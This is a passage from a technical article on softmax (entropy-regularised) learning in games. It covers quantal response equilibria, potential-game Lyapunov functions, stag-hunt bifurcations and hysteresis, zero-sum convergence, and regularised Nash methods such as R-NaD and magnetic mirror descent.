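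The discount factor γ leaves the equilibrium policy at 0.227 but changes its stability. At T = 1, the equilibrium attracts the learners as long as γ is below about 0.75. At that value it becomes unstable and a stable cycle appears around it. Above about 0.95, the equilibrium attracts only pairs whose policies are exactly equal. These thresholds depend on the temperature. In the model with γ = 0.8, a pair that starts with both programs at 0.9 eventually converges to 0.227, but it takes at least 40 million steps. Real runs do not stay exactly symmetric, because chance soon makes the two programs differ.

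The initial estimates also matter. When Goll and colleagues set them near 25, the highest value any action could have at γ = 0.8, the metastable phases disappeared but the oscillations remained. They expect similar behavior in other games, including some with γ = 0, although they analyzed only the prisoner's dilemma in detail.

### Self-play at a fixed temperature

Garrido-Merchán (2026) interprets a QRE as the fixed point of self-play among softmax agents whose temperature is never lowered. He thinks many multi-agent programs are trained this way, and he concludes that such training converges to a Nash equilibrium of the game with the entropy bonus described earlier.

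The description of the fixed point is correct, but the conclusion about convergence is too strong for plain Q-learning, given the oscillations at T = 1 and γ = 0.8. A flat policy curve also does not confirm that a run has reached the fixed point. In a metastable phase, the policies barely change while the estimate for a rarely used action still drifts, so Goll and colleagues recommend examining all the estimates as well as the policies.

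## Potential games, where all players share one free energy

In a potential game, softmax learners move down a single free energy together, although each of them responds only to its own payoffs. A game has a potential if one function φ of the joint action matches every player's gains. Whenever player k switches from action i to action j while the others keep their actions a, the function must satisfy

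uₖ(j, a) − uₖ(i, a) = φ(j, a) − φ(i, a).

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 has such a function. If φ is 0 for mutual cooperation, it is 2 when one player defects, because that player gains 2 by defecting. The other player then gains 1 by defecting too, so φ is 3 for mutual defection. The potential is highest where the players' total payoff is lowest because it measures each player's incentive to switch actions, not their welfare.

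If the players mix, let Φ(x) be the expected value of φ. The common free energy is

F(x) = −Φ(x) − T Σₖ H(xₖ).

When a single player changes strategy, F changes by exactly as much as that player's own free energy. No such function exists for matching pennies, as shown earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma at T = 1, the common free energy falls from −3.136 at even mixing to −3.566 at the QRE, even though each learner's own free energy rises.

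### Why the common free energy falls

Write gₖ(i) = rₖ(i) − T ln xₖ(i) for the payoff of action i plus a bonus that grows as the action becomes rarer. The smooth Q-learning dynamics then take the form

dxₖ(i)/dt = xₖ(i) [gₖ(i) − ḡₖ],

where ḡₖ is the average of gₖ over the player's actions, weighted by their probabilities. The slope of F with respect to xₖ(i) is −gₖ(i), apart from terms that are the same for all of a player's actions. Those terms cancel because the probabilities always sum to 1. Multiplying each slope by the speed of the corresponding probability and adding up gives

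dF/dt = −Σₖ Σᵢ xₖ(i) gₖ(i) [gₖ(i) − ḡₖ] = −Σₖ Var(gₖ).

The same variance appeared earlier for a single learner with fixed payoffs. In a potential game, the players' variances add up. F therefore falls until gₖ is the same for all of a player's actions, which is the condition for a QRE if every action has positive probability. Because F cannot fall forever, it is a Lyapunov function, and the learners cannot cycle.

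*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) uses this argument to prove that smooth Q-learning converges to a connected set of QRE. If the QRE are isolated points, as in the examples below, the learners converge to one of them. The result also holds for players with different temperatures and for weighted potential games, in which player k's gain is a positive constant wₖ times the change in φ. In F, player k's entropy is then multiplied by Tₖ/wₖ. Every coordination game with two players and two actions has a weighted potential.

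Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that the same function, F, also falls under the logit dynamics. While the opponents' strategies stay fixed, a player's own free energy is strictly convex and has its minimum at the softmax response, so moving straight towards that response lowers it immediately. At any instant, the effects of all the players' movements on F add up, so F falls even when everyone moves at once. The proof also covers noise other than softmax, with the matching cost function in place of the entropy term.

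The convergence proof for stochastic fictitious play needs an extra step, because random jumps could in principle carry play through a continuum of rest points, each with a slightly higher F than the last. Hofbauer and Sandholm ruled this out with Sard's theorem, which implies that if F is smooth enough, its values at the rest points contain no interval, so no such continuum exists. Play then approaches the set of QRE with probability one. If a linear approximation also determines the stability of every QRE, play converges to a stable one.

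*Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2005) extended the result to large populations, such as drivers choosing routes through a road network. Such a game has a potential if an extra user of route A affects the payoff of route B as much as an extra user of B affects the payoff of A. Road congestion meets this condition because routes affect each other only through the roads they share.

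These theorems do not cover plain Q-learning, which can oscillate permanently in the prisoner's dilemma, as described earlier, although that game has a potential.

### Two stag hunts

A common free energy guarantees that learners settle, but it can have several minima. Kianercy and Galstyan illustrate this with a stag hunt in which each hunter earns 6 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter earns 0 and the other earns 3. When the partner hunts the stag with probability y, hunting the stag earns 6y on average and hunting hares earns 2 + y, a difference of 5y − 2. In the game's three Nash equilibria, both hunt the stag, both hunt hares, or each hunts the stag with probability 0.4.

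In any QRE of this game, both hunters have the same stag probability x. A hunter is more inclined to hunt the stag if the partner is likely to do so. If one hunter had a higher stag probability, the partner's response would have to be higher still, which is a contradiction. The QRE are therefore the solutions of

ln[x/(1 − x)] = (5x − 2)/T.

At T = 0.5 the solutions are 0.997, 0.329 and 0.022. The potential is 3 if both hunt the stag, 2 if both hunt hares and 0 otherwise, so F is −3.003 at the stag-side QRE, −2.020 at the hare-side QRE and −1.859 at the one between them. The stag-side and hare-side QREs are minima of F, and the middle one is a saddle point. If both hunters start with the same stag probability, they end up hunting the stag if that probability is above 0.329 and hares if it is below.

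If the payoff for hunting a hare alone rises from 3 to 5, the two pure equilibria still have payoffs of 6 and 2, but the stag's advantage becomes 3y − 2. The stag hunt introduced at the start has the same advantage, and therefore the same QRE. The table gives the stag probability at each QRE. When there are three QRE, the middle one is unstable.

| T | Lone hare pays 3 | Lone hare pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
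| 0.25 | 0.0003, 0.374, 1.000 | 0.0003, 0.765, 0.976 |
| 0.3 | 0.001, 0.367, 1.000 | 0.001, 0.815, 0.938 |
| 0.5 | 0.022, 0.329, 0.997 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.117, 0.234, 0.985 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.653 | 0.402 |

With a payoff of 3 for the lone hare, only the stag-side QRE remains above a temperature of about 0.73, so exploration at that level moves hunters who would otherwise be stuck with hares to the stag side. With a payoff of 5, only the hare-side QRE remains above about 0.32, so exploration leaves them with the worse outcome.

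The surviving QRE is the one on the side of the risk-dominant equilibrium. Against a partner who mixes evenly, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 3, while hunting the hare has an expected payoff of 2.5 in the original game and 3.5 in the changed one. At high temperature both hunters mix almost evenly, so this comparison determines which animal they hunt more often. The payoff for hunting a hare alone therefore determines which QRE survives, even though no one hunts a hare alone in either pure equilibrium.

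### How an equilibrium disappears

Whether a QRE is stable depends on how strongly each hunter reacts to the other. In the original game, if the partner's stag probability rises by a small amount, the softmax response rises by 5x(1 − x)/T times as much. At T = 0.5, this factor is 0.22 at the hare-side QRE, so a disturbance dies out as the hunters respond to each other. At the middle QRE it is 2.2, so a disturbance grows.

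As T rises, hunters at the hare-side QRE try the stag more often, so this QRE moves up while the middle one moves down. The two meet at x = 0.176, where the factor is exactly 1 and T = 5 × 0.176 × 0.824 ≈ 0.73. Above that temperature neither exists, and hunters who had settled on hares move to the stag side. Mathematicians call this meeting and disappearance of a stable and an unstable rest point a saddle-node bifurcation. With a lone-hare payoff of 5, the same thing happens on the stag side, at x = 0.878 and T ≈ 0.32.

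A small change in temperature can therefore have a large effect on payoffs. In the changed game, the hunters earn 5.29 each at the stag-side QRE when T = 0.32, but end up earning 2.00 each when T = 0.33.

The fall is slow when the temperature is just above the threshold, because the forces on the learners almost cancel near where the equilibrium used to be. According to the smooth Q-learning equation, hunters who start at the QRE for T = 0.32 and then learn at T = 0.33 take about 39 units of time, or about 1,300 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, before their probability of hunting the stag drops below one half. At T = 0.5 they take about 6 units. A run near such a threshold may therefore look settled while the strategies are still changing slowly.

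### Raising the temperature and lowering it again

Returning to the old temperature does not undo the change. Suppose the hunters in the game with a lone-hare payoff of 5 have settled on the stag at T = 0.1 and earn almost exactly 6 each. If the temperature rises slowly to 0.5, they follow the stag-side QRE until it vanishes and then switch to hares. When the temperature falls back to 0.1, they stay on the hare side, which remains stable throughout, and earn 2 each. This dependence on past temperatures is called hysteresis.

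The switch is permanent because a gap with no QREs separates the two sides. If both hunters chose the stag with a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, the hare would be the better choice for each, so each one's softmax response would be to choose the stag with a probability below 1/2. So no QRE lies between 1/2 and 2/3 at any temperature. The principal branch, which starts at even mixing, stays below 1/2 and leads to the hare. In the original game, the gap runs from 0.4 to 1/2, and the principal branch leads to the stag.

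Leonardos and Piliouras simulated such a cycle in a stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 0, 2 and 1.5, in which hunting hares is risk-dominant. The learners began near joint stag hunting, explored more and then less, and ended up hunting hares. One player's exploration is enough to cause this. In the game above with a lone-hare payoff of 5, a hunter with a temperature above 1.44 hunts the stag less than two thirds of the time, even if the partner always hunts it. A partner who hardly explores then switches to hares, and both keep hunting hares after the exploration stops.

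The direction of the switch is less predictable when the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. In Leonardos and Piliouras's version of the "battle of the sexes", both players earn 0 unless they choose the same action. The first action pays row 1.5 and column 1, and the second pays row 1 and column 2. If only row explores heavily, it plays both actions about equally often. Column then chooses the second action, which earns it about 1 rather than 0.5, and row follows once it stops exploring. If only column explores heavily, row chooses the first action and column later follows. In both cases, the player who does not explore gets its preferred outcome. When both explore, the result depends on how much each explores and when.

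Leonardos and Piliouras also proved that a period of exploration in a potential game can multiply or divide the players' eventual payoffs by any factor, however large.

### Extra rest points in a game with one Nash equilibrium

In the stag hunts, each stable QRE at low temperature lies near a pure Nash equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan found that learners can also have several stable rest points in a game with only one Nash equilibrium.

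Let x and y be the probabilities that the row and column players choose action 1. Suppose the advantage of action 1 over action 2 is y + 0.1 for row and x − 0.8 for column. The advantage for row is always positive, so row chooses action 1 at any Nash equilibrium. With x = 1, the advantage for column is 0.2, so column also chooses action 1. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (x, y) = (1, 1).

If row has a temperature of 0.3 and column one of 0.02, there are three QRE:

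| | x | y | Common free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the Nash equilibrium | 0.975 | 1.000 | −0.308 |
| Unstable | 0.781 | 0.282 | |
| Extra stable rest point | 0.583 | 0.00002 | −0.262 |

At the extra rest point, the column player nearly always chooses action 2. Action 1 then gives the row player an advantage of only 0.1, and at a temperature of 0.3 row chooses it 58 per cent of the time. Column would switch only if row chose action 1 more than 80 per cent of the time, so each player's behavior keeps the other's in place.

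This game has the potential xy + 0.1x − 0.8y. Without exploration, its only local maximum is at (1, 1). Row's entropy term creates the second minimum of F by keeping x below the level at which column would switch actions.

The extra rest point exists only if row explores. When column's temperature is close to zero, row's temperature must be above about 0.07. Below that, row chooses action 1 more than 80 per cent of the time whatever column does. When row's temperature is above about 0.79, row chooses action 1 less than 80 per cent of the time even if column always chooses it. The rest point near the Nash equilibrium then disappears, leaving only the extra one.

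Kianercy and Galstyan also state, incorrectly, that extra rest points cannot occur when both players have the same temperature. Rescaling a player's payoffs is equivalent to rescaling that player's temperature. If column's payoffs are multiplied by 15, the game therefore has the same three QRE at a common temperature of 0.3, and its only Nash equilibrium is still (1, 1).

The payoffs do not have to differ in scale either. If the advantages are y + 0.01 and x − 0.9, learners who share a temperature of 0.05 can rest near (0.55, 0.001), although the only Nash equilibrium is again (1, 1). Kianercy and Galstyan reduce the condition for new rest points to a quadratic equation in T, but they overlook the case where both solutions are positive.

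### Players who revise one at a time

Q-learners and fictitious players average over many rounds, so each responds to the other's typical behavior. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, introduced a process without such averages. Each player holds a single action. From time to time, one player gets a chance to revise and chooses by softmax against the others' current actions. Some papers, such as *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010), also call this random process "logit dynamics", but here that name refers only to the differential equation.

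Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, derives the long-run behavior of this process in potential games. Suppose joint actions a and b differ only in one player's action. When that player revises, the probability of moving from a to b, divided by the probability of moving from b to a, is exp((φ(b) − φ(a))/T). Now let the long-run probability of each joint action be

π(a) = exp(φ(a)/T)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The process then moves from a to b exactly as often as from b to a. This holds for every such pair, so the distribution does not change over time. It is the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, with −φ as the energy. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) notes that it does not depend on how often each player gets to revise.

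In the stag hunt with a lone-hare payoff of 3, at T = 0.5, the weights are e⁶ for both players hunting stag, e⁴ for both hunting hare and 1 for each mismatch. In the long run, the players therefore both hunt stag 88 per cent of the time and both hunt hare 12 per cent of the time. They keep switching between these two outcomes, taking on average about 820 revisions to go from stag to hare and about 110 to go back, so their starting point eventually makes no difference. Q-learners with very small learning rates instead stay with whichever outcome they reached first.

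### Independent strategies and the same free energy

The two results come from minimising the same free energy over different sets. For any probability distribution π over joint actions, let

F(π) = −Σ π(a) φ(a) − T H(π).

The derivation of the softmax rule also applies to joint actions, so the Gibbs distribution is the only minimum. If the players must choose independently, π is the product of their strategies, and its entropy is the sum of theirs. F(π) then becomes −Φ(x) − T Σₖ H(xₖ), the function that falls during learning. Its stationary points are the QRE. There can be several because a mixture of two product distributions is usually not a product distribution, so the convexity argument for a single minimum no longer applies. Physicists call restricting π to product distributions a mean-field approximation.

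| Stag hunt, T = 0.5 | Both stag | Both hare | One of each | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs distribution | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.4% | −3.066 |
| Stag-side QRE | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | −3.003 |
| Hare-side QRE | 0.1% | 95.6% | 4.4% | −2.020 |
| Middle QRE | 10.8% | 45.1% | 44.1% | −1.859 |

Independent players cannot reproduce the Gibbs distribution, in which each player hunts the stag 87.9 per cent of the time. Two independent players who each hunted the stag that often would choose different actions in 21 per cent of rounds.

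The same happens when both players revise at the same moment. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) derives the long-run distribution for simultaneous revision, which generally differs from the Gibbs distribution. In the stag hunt, each player then responds to the other's previous action. Both hunt the stag 77 per cent of the time, both hunt hares 1.5 per cent, and they mismatch the remaining 21 per cent. The players' actions are independent under this distribution, but it is not a QRE, because each player responds to a single past action rather than to a probability.

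The conditions for the Gibbs formula are also stricter than those for the learning equations to converge. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, consider three people in a line who each want to match the average choice of their neighbors. The person in the middle has two neighbors, and so gives each half the weight that the people at the ends give to their only neighbor. No Gibbs distribution is consistent with their choices, but smooth Q-learning still converges because the game has a weighted potential. Similarly, when two hunters have different temperatures, F is still a Lyapunov function for their learning, but there is no single T to use in exp(φ/T).

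### Large populations

In a large population, the two descriptions apply on different time scales. Blume and Durlauf consider many people who each choose between +1 and −1. If the average choice is m, choosing +1 pays Jm and choosing −1 pays −Jm. A QRE must satisfy m = tanh(Jm/T). When J = 1 and T = 0.5, the solutions are m = 0 and m = ±0.957. At m = ±0.957, about 98 per cent of people make the same choice.

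If people revise one at a time, the Gibbs distribution also has an average of 0, by symmetry, but the population nearly always has a large majority for one of the two choices. The QRE at m = 0 therefore gives the correct long-run average but describes the population poorly at any given moment.

Over any fixed period, a large enough population closely follows the equation dm/dt = tanh(Jm/T) − m, which is a form of the logit dynamics. It moves to one of the stable QRE and stays nearby. Chance revisions carry it to the other only over much longer periods. If +1 also has a small payoff advantage, both majorities can remain stable in the equation, but the population will eventually spend more time with a majority for +1. Hofbauer and Sandholm's 2005 paper similarly distinguishes the "medium run", in which a population can stay near one equilibrium for a long time, from the "long run", in which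 it repeatedly leaves every equilibrium.

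## Zero-sum games: exploration stops the cycling but shifts the equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Matching pennies has no common free energy, but exploration still makes its learners settle. Without exploration, they circle the Nash equilibrium forever. At any positive temperature, they spiral into a single QRE, but this is usually not the Nash equilibrium, and an opponent can exploit a player who stops there.

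### Orbits without exploration

Let x and y be the probabilities with which row and column show heads in matching pennies, and let u = ln[x/(1 − x)] and v = ln[y/(1 − y)] be their log-odds. Heads earns row 2(2y − 1) more than tails, and it earns column 2(2x − 1) less. The smooth Q-learning dynamics are therefore

du/dt = 2(2y − 1) − Tu,

dv/dt = −2(2x − 1) − Tv.

At T = 0, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant because the two players' movements have opposite effects on it that cancel. Players who start at (0.5, 0.8) therefore stay on a closed curve around (0.5, 0.5). Each player's probability of heads swings between 0.2 and 0.8, and a lap takes 7.0 units of time. The players' possible gains from switching to a best response always total at least 0.6.

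The strategies' averages over a full lap match the equilibrium. After a lap, u is back at its starting value, so the average of 2(2y − 1) over the lap is zero. Column's average probability of heads is therefore exactly 0.5, and the same argument applies to row. Averages are easy to compute for a short table of probabilities, but Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks. This is one reason to want the strategies themselves to converge.

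Learners that update in steps of finite size spiral away from the equilibrium. If both players change their log-odds in steps of 0.1 units of time, for example, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about half a per cent per step when they are near it. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) cites a proof that several variants of multiplicative weights, the discrete-time counterpart of the replicator equation, fail to converge in this sense.

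### From orbits to spirals

A positive temperature adds the terms −Tu and −Tv, which pull both players towards even mixing. Near the equilibrium, each lap multiplies their distance from it by exp(−2πT). The distance falls by 47 per cent per lap at T = 0.1 and by 96 per cent at T = 0.5.

When each player has two actions, the area argument given earlier proves convergence. Kianercy and Galstyan show that the QRE is also unique in games like this one. One player wants to match and the other to mismatch, so one response curve rises and the other falls, and they can cross only once. Proving convergence in games with more actions requires a Lyapunov function.

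### The Lyapunov function

Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, found one for the logit dynamics. It measures how far each player's free energy is above the lowest value that player could reach against the opponent's current strategy:

V(x, y) = [F_row(x, y) − min F_row] + [F_column(x, y) − min F_column].

Here x and y stand for whole strategies, and each minimum is over that player's own strategy. With softmax noise, as shown earlier, each bracket is T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the player's strategy from its softmax response. V is therefore never negative and is zero only at a QRE.

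Adding the two free energies cancels the payoffs, because the game is zero-sum. This leaves

V(x, y) = T ln Σᵢ exp(r(i)/T) + T ln Σⱼ exp(c(j)/T) − T H(x) − T H(y),

where r(i) is the payoff of row's action i against y, and c(j) is the payoff of column's action j against x. The first two terms are convex, and the entropy terms are strictly convex. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, so the game has exactly one QRE.

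To see that V falls, write sₖ for the softmax response towards which the logit dynamics move player k's strategy xₖ. Each player's movement changes what the other can earn, but these effects enter the two brackets with opposite signs and cancel. What remains is

dV/dt = −T Σₖ [KL(sₖ‖xₖ) + KL(xₖ‖sₖ)],

where the sum runs over both players and KL(p‖q) is the divergence of p from q. The second divergence, summed over the players and multiplied by T, is V itself. V therefore shrinks by at least a factor of e per unit of time, and the logit dynamics reach the QRE from every starting point. Hofbauer and Sandholm used a similar function to prove that stochastic fictitious play converges in zero-sum games.

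The cancellation holds only when the players adjust gradually. In matching pennies at T = 0.5, V is 0.39 at (0.5, 0.8), but it rises to 1.10 if the row player jumps straight to its softmax response, as in the earlier turn-taking example.

The proof also covers rescaled zero-sum games, in which one player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive constant or changed by amounts that this player cannot influence. These include every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is mixed, such as the Ochs game. Hofbauer and Hopkins also proved a converse for any other two-player game with an isolated equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. In such a game, some form of noise, not necessarily softmax, makes the corresponding noisy equilibrium unstable when the noise is small.

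### Networks of zero-sum games

Leonardos and colleagues extended convergence to networks. Each player chooses one strategy and uses it against all of its neighbors, and the players' total payoffs, multiplied by positive weights wₖ, always add up to zero. The proof uses the distance from a QRE p to the current strategies x:

D = Σₖ wₖ KL(pₖ‖xₖ).

Under the smooth Q-learning dynamics, the payoff terms in dD/dt again cancel, leaving

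dD/dt = −Σₖ wₖ Tₖ [KL(pₖ‖xₖ) + KL(xₖ‖pₖ)].

If every temperature is positive, D falls at least as fast as exp(−T_min t), where T_min is the lowest temperature in the network. The learners therefore converge to the same QRE from any start in which all actions have positive probability. If all temperatures are zero and p is a Nash equilibrium that uses every action, D stays constant, which is why the learners orbit the equilibrium in matching pennies.

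Players can have different temperatures. They can also have different learning rates, because dividing each weight wₖ by player k's learning rate restores the cancellation. But the zero-sum condition is essential. In the three-player matching pennies described earlier, no positive weights make the payoffs add up to zero, and learners spiral away from the equilibrium at T = 0.4.

The condition on the temperatures also affects whether learning reaches a consistent outcome. Leonardos and colleagues simulated a chain of seven players who each want to match the next player and mismatch the previous one, with a fixed opponent at each end. The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, in which the odd-numbered players play tails and the even-numbered ones are indifferent. In 100 runs without exploration, the even-numbered players ended with different mixtures each time. When only the first three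 players explored, the fourth and sixth still had no consistent outcome. When all seven explored, every run reached the same QRE. In a two-player version of matching pennies, however, it was enough for one player to explore.

### The price of convergence

The value of a zero-sum game is the highest average payoff that row can guarantee whatever column does. It is also the most that row can earn on average if column plays well. Suppose row receives 2 if both players show heads, 1 if both show tails, and −1 otherwise. If column shows heads with probability y, row earns 3y − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2y from tails. At the Nash equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 0.4, and the value is 0.2.

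The QRE satisfies

ln[x/(1 − x)] = (5y − 2)/T,

ln[y/(1 − y)] = (2 − 5x)/T.

The table shows its solutions. "Row secures" is what row's strategy earns against a best-responding column player, and "column concedes" is what a best-responding row player would earn against column's strategy. The last column gives the number of updates needed to halve a small distance from the QRE if both players know their exact average payoffs and use the best constant learning rate.

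| T | Row shows heads | Column shows heads | Row secures | Column concedes | Updates to halve distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.427 | −0.034 | 0.282 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.023 | 0.218 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.380 | 0.102 | 0.241 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.183 | 0.215 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 20,000 |
| Nash | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 | |

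At T = 1, row's strategy guarantees only about a ninth of the value, since row earns just 0.023 against an opponent who always shows tails. This weakness is not visible in row's rewards during training, because the column player is exploring too, and row earns 0.196 at the QRE. The loss is still well within the bound T ln n.

Lowering the temperature T reduces the loss but slows learning. As T falls, the players rotate around the QRE faster relative to the pull towards it, so they need a smaller learning rate to avoid overshooting. At low temperatures, cutting T tenfold requires about a hundred times as many updates.

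### Lowering the temperature or moving the reference

One remedy is to lower the temperature while learning continues. Leonardos and colleagues suggest doing this slowly enough for the learners to stay close to the current QRE. In their version of matching pennies, two such schedules led to the Nash equilibrium, but cooling may have different effects in other games.

The other remedy keeps the temperature fixed and changes the strategy the learner is pulled towards. An entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a penalty of T times the divergence from even mixing. If a reference strategy ρ replaces even mixing, the best response becomes proportional to ρ(i) exp(r(i)/T), the formula for a player with habits. Once the learners have settled, their strategies become the new reference, and they start another round.

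If a round leaves the strategies unchanged, ρ(i) must be proportional to ρ(i) exp(r(i)/T), so all the actions in use have the same payoff. If every action is in use, the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *NashPG* that if the game has a Nash equilibrium that uses every action, each round moves the players closer to any such equilibrium, and they converge to a Nash equilibrium.

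Here are the rounds for the game above, with T = 1 throughout. Distance is the divergence of the players' strategies from the Nash equilibrium, summed over both players.

| Round | Row shows heads | Column shows heads | Row secures | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.0403 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.023 | 0.0160 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.137 | 0.0066 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.170 | 0.0027 |
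| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.136 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.160 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.199 | 0.000005 |

The distance falls every round, but the payoff that row secures dips in round 4 because the players are still spiralling. The shift also shrinks as the reference improves. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) proves that the players' divergence from the reference after a round is at most the reference's exploitability divided by the penalty weight.

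Julien Perolat and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD. It powered DeepNash, their 2022 program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. In 2023, Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced magnetic mirror descent, which chooses each new strategy π to maximise

Σ π(i) q(i) − T KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_old),

where q(i) is the estimated value of action i, and the last term keeps the step small. The step size η has to be small relative to T. With a fixed uniform reference the method converges to a QRE, so, as *NashDreamer* (2026) points out, it generally remains exploitable. *NashDreamer* also states that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent with a changing reference or a falling penalty. For a changing reference this overlooks the theorem of Yu and colleagues, which applies when the learners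 solve each round exactly.

The reference can also change continuously. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) uses a running average of past strategies as the reference and proves convergence for learners who start near the equilibrium. Convergence from other starting points is only a conjecture, and the method can fail when the pull towards the reference is too strong.

### How fast players can reach Nash equilibrium

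Recent theorems concern how fast the gap, which is the sum of both players' exploitability, falls for the strategies actually in use. The rate depends on what the players observe.

Plain Q-learners face the hardest case, in which players see only their own rewards. Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that in this case the gap after t rounds cannot in general shrink faster than t^(−1/4), compared with t^(−1/2) for averages. They consider pairs of games with slightly different payoffs, in which column's equilibrium strategy makes both of row's actions equally good. The closer column gets to equilibrium, the less row can learn from its rewards about which game they are playing.

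They also show why a constant temperature T should depend on the length of the run. After t rounds, the remaining distance to the QRE is of order 1/(T√t), while the shift in equilibrium adds a gap of order T. The two balance when T is about t^(−1/4), but the guarantee then holds only near the planned end of the run. The natural solution is to lower T as t^(−1/4) during the run, but they could not prove that this works with entropy regularization, because convergence can be too slow when an equilibrium strategy leaves some actions unused.

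Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, solved this by replacing the entropy term with a penalty of −Σ ln x(i), which makes the size of updates easier to control when an action is rare. They lower the penalty's weight roughly as t^(−1/4), and with high probability the gap shrinks at the best possible rate in every round.

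The other rates come from *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) and *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024). Abe and colleagues keep the penalty constant and pull the players towards a blend of their initial strategy and a periodically updated reference. The initial strategy's share of the blend shrinks over time. The table ignores logarithmic factors, and d is the number of actions per player.

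| What players observe | Result | Gap after t rounds | Extra rounds to cut the gap tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rewards only | Fiegel and colleagues (2026) | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Own rewards and the opponent's actions | Zhang | √(d/t) | 100 times as many |
| Exact average payoff of every action | Abe and colleagues | 1/t | 10 times as many |
| The same, with random noise | Abe and colleagues | t^(−1/7) | 10 million times as many |

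The first two rates are the best possible. The last two hold for a wider class of games, including some with more than two players.

### Large games

The evidence for games too large for a table of probabilities comes mostly from benchmarks. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculated exact exploitability in five games with millions of decision points, including versions of tic-tac-toe where players cannot see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, R-NaD and three other specialised methods failed to outperform magnetic mirror descent and two general-purpose methods, including the widely used PPO. The three better methods all reward high payoffs, encourage randomness and limit the size of each update.

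Yu and colleagues suspected that R-NaD's weakness was its update rule, not its moving reference. Their method, NashPG, combines a moving reference with PPO. Its exploitability was equal to or lower than that of earlier methods on three standard games, including Leduc poker, but their convergence theorem does not cover this practical version.

A moving reference should help most when many actions are bad, because a uniform reference keeps pulling players towards them. *EMAgnet* (2026) tested this by adding a forfeit action, with an outcome worse than any normal result, to every decision in three small games. Its method, which uses a moving average of the learner's own parameters as the reference, reached the lowest final exploitability in all three. In one of the games, a biased rock-paper-scissors, all the methods had done about equally well without the forfeit action.

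However, the strongest Stratego program, Ataraxos, uses a fixed reference and a falling penalty. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Ataraxos's main training run cost about one five-hundredth as much as that of DeepNash, which never reached the level of the best human players.

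Ataraxos lowers the penalty and the size of its updates together, much as the small game above requires. When Sokota and colleagues lowered the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. When they lowered it too slowly, the program stayed weak. No theorem guarantees that their schedule leads to a Nash equilibrium, and Stratego is too large for anyone to calculate the program's exploitability. The match provides indirect evidence about its exploitability, because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had 20 games to look for a weakness.

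## Games in which exploring learners never settle

Softmax learners can miss Nash equilibrium by settling at a QRE that differs from it, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or by never settling at all. Only the second can happen in a game that James Jordan published in 1993, because its only Nash equilibrium is also its only QRE. Learners who explore too little do not reach that equilibrium.

### Three-player matching pennies

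Jordan's game is the three-player matching pennies described earlier, in which player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. It is a Nash equilibrium for every player to choose heads and tails with equal probability, and this is also the only QRE at every temperature. If player 1 favored heads in a QRE, player 3 would favor tails, so player 2 would favor tails, and then player 1 would too, contradicting the assumption.

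Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of heads, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ their log-odds. If all three learn at the same rate, the smooth Q-learning dynamics are

du₁/dt = 2(2p₂ − 1) − Tu₁,

du₂/dt = 2(2p₃ − 1) − Tu₂,

du₃/dt = −2(2p₁ − 1) − Tu₃.

Near even mixing, 2p − 1 is approximately u/2, so the payoff terms become u₂, u₃ and −u₁. Now suppose that a small deviation grows in proportion to exp(μt). Then (μ + T)u₁ = u₂, (μ + T)u₂ = u₃ and (μ + T)u₃ = −u₁. Multiplying the three equations together gives

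(μ + T)³ = −1.

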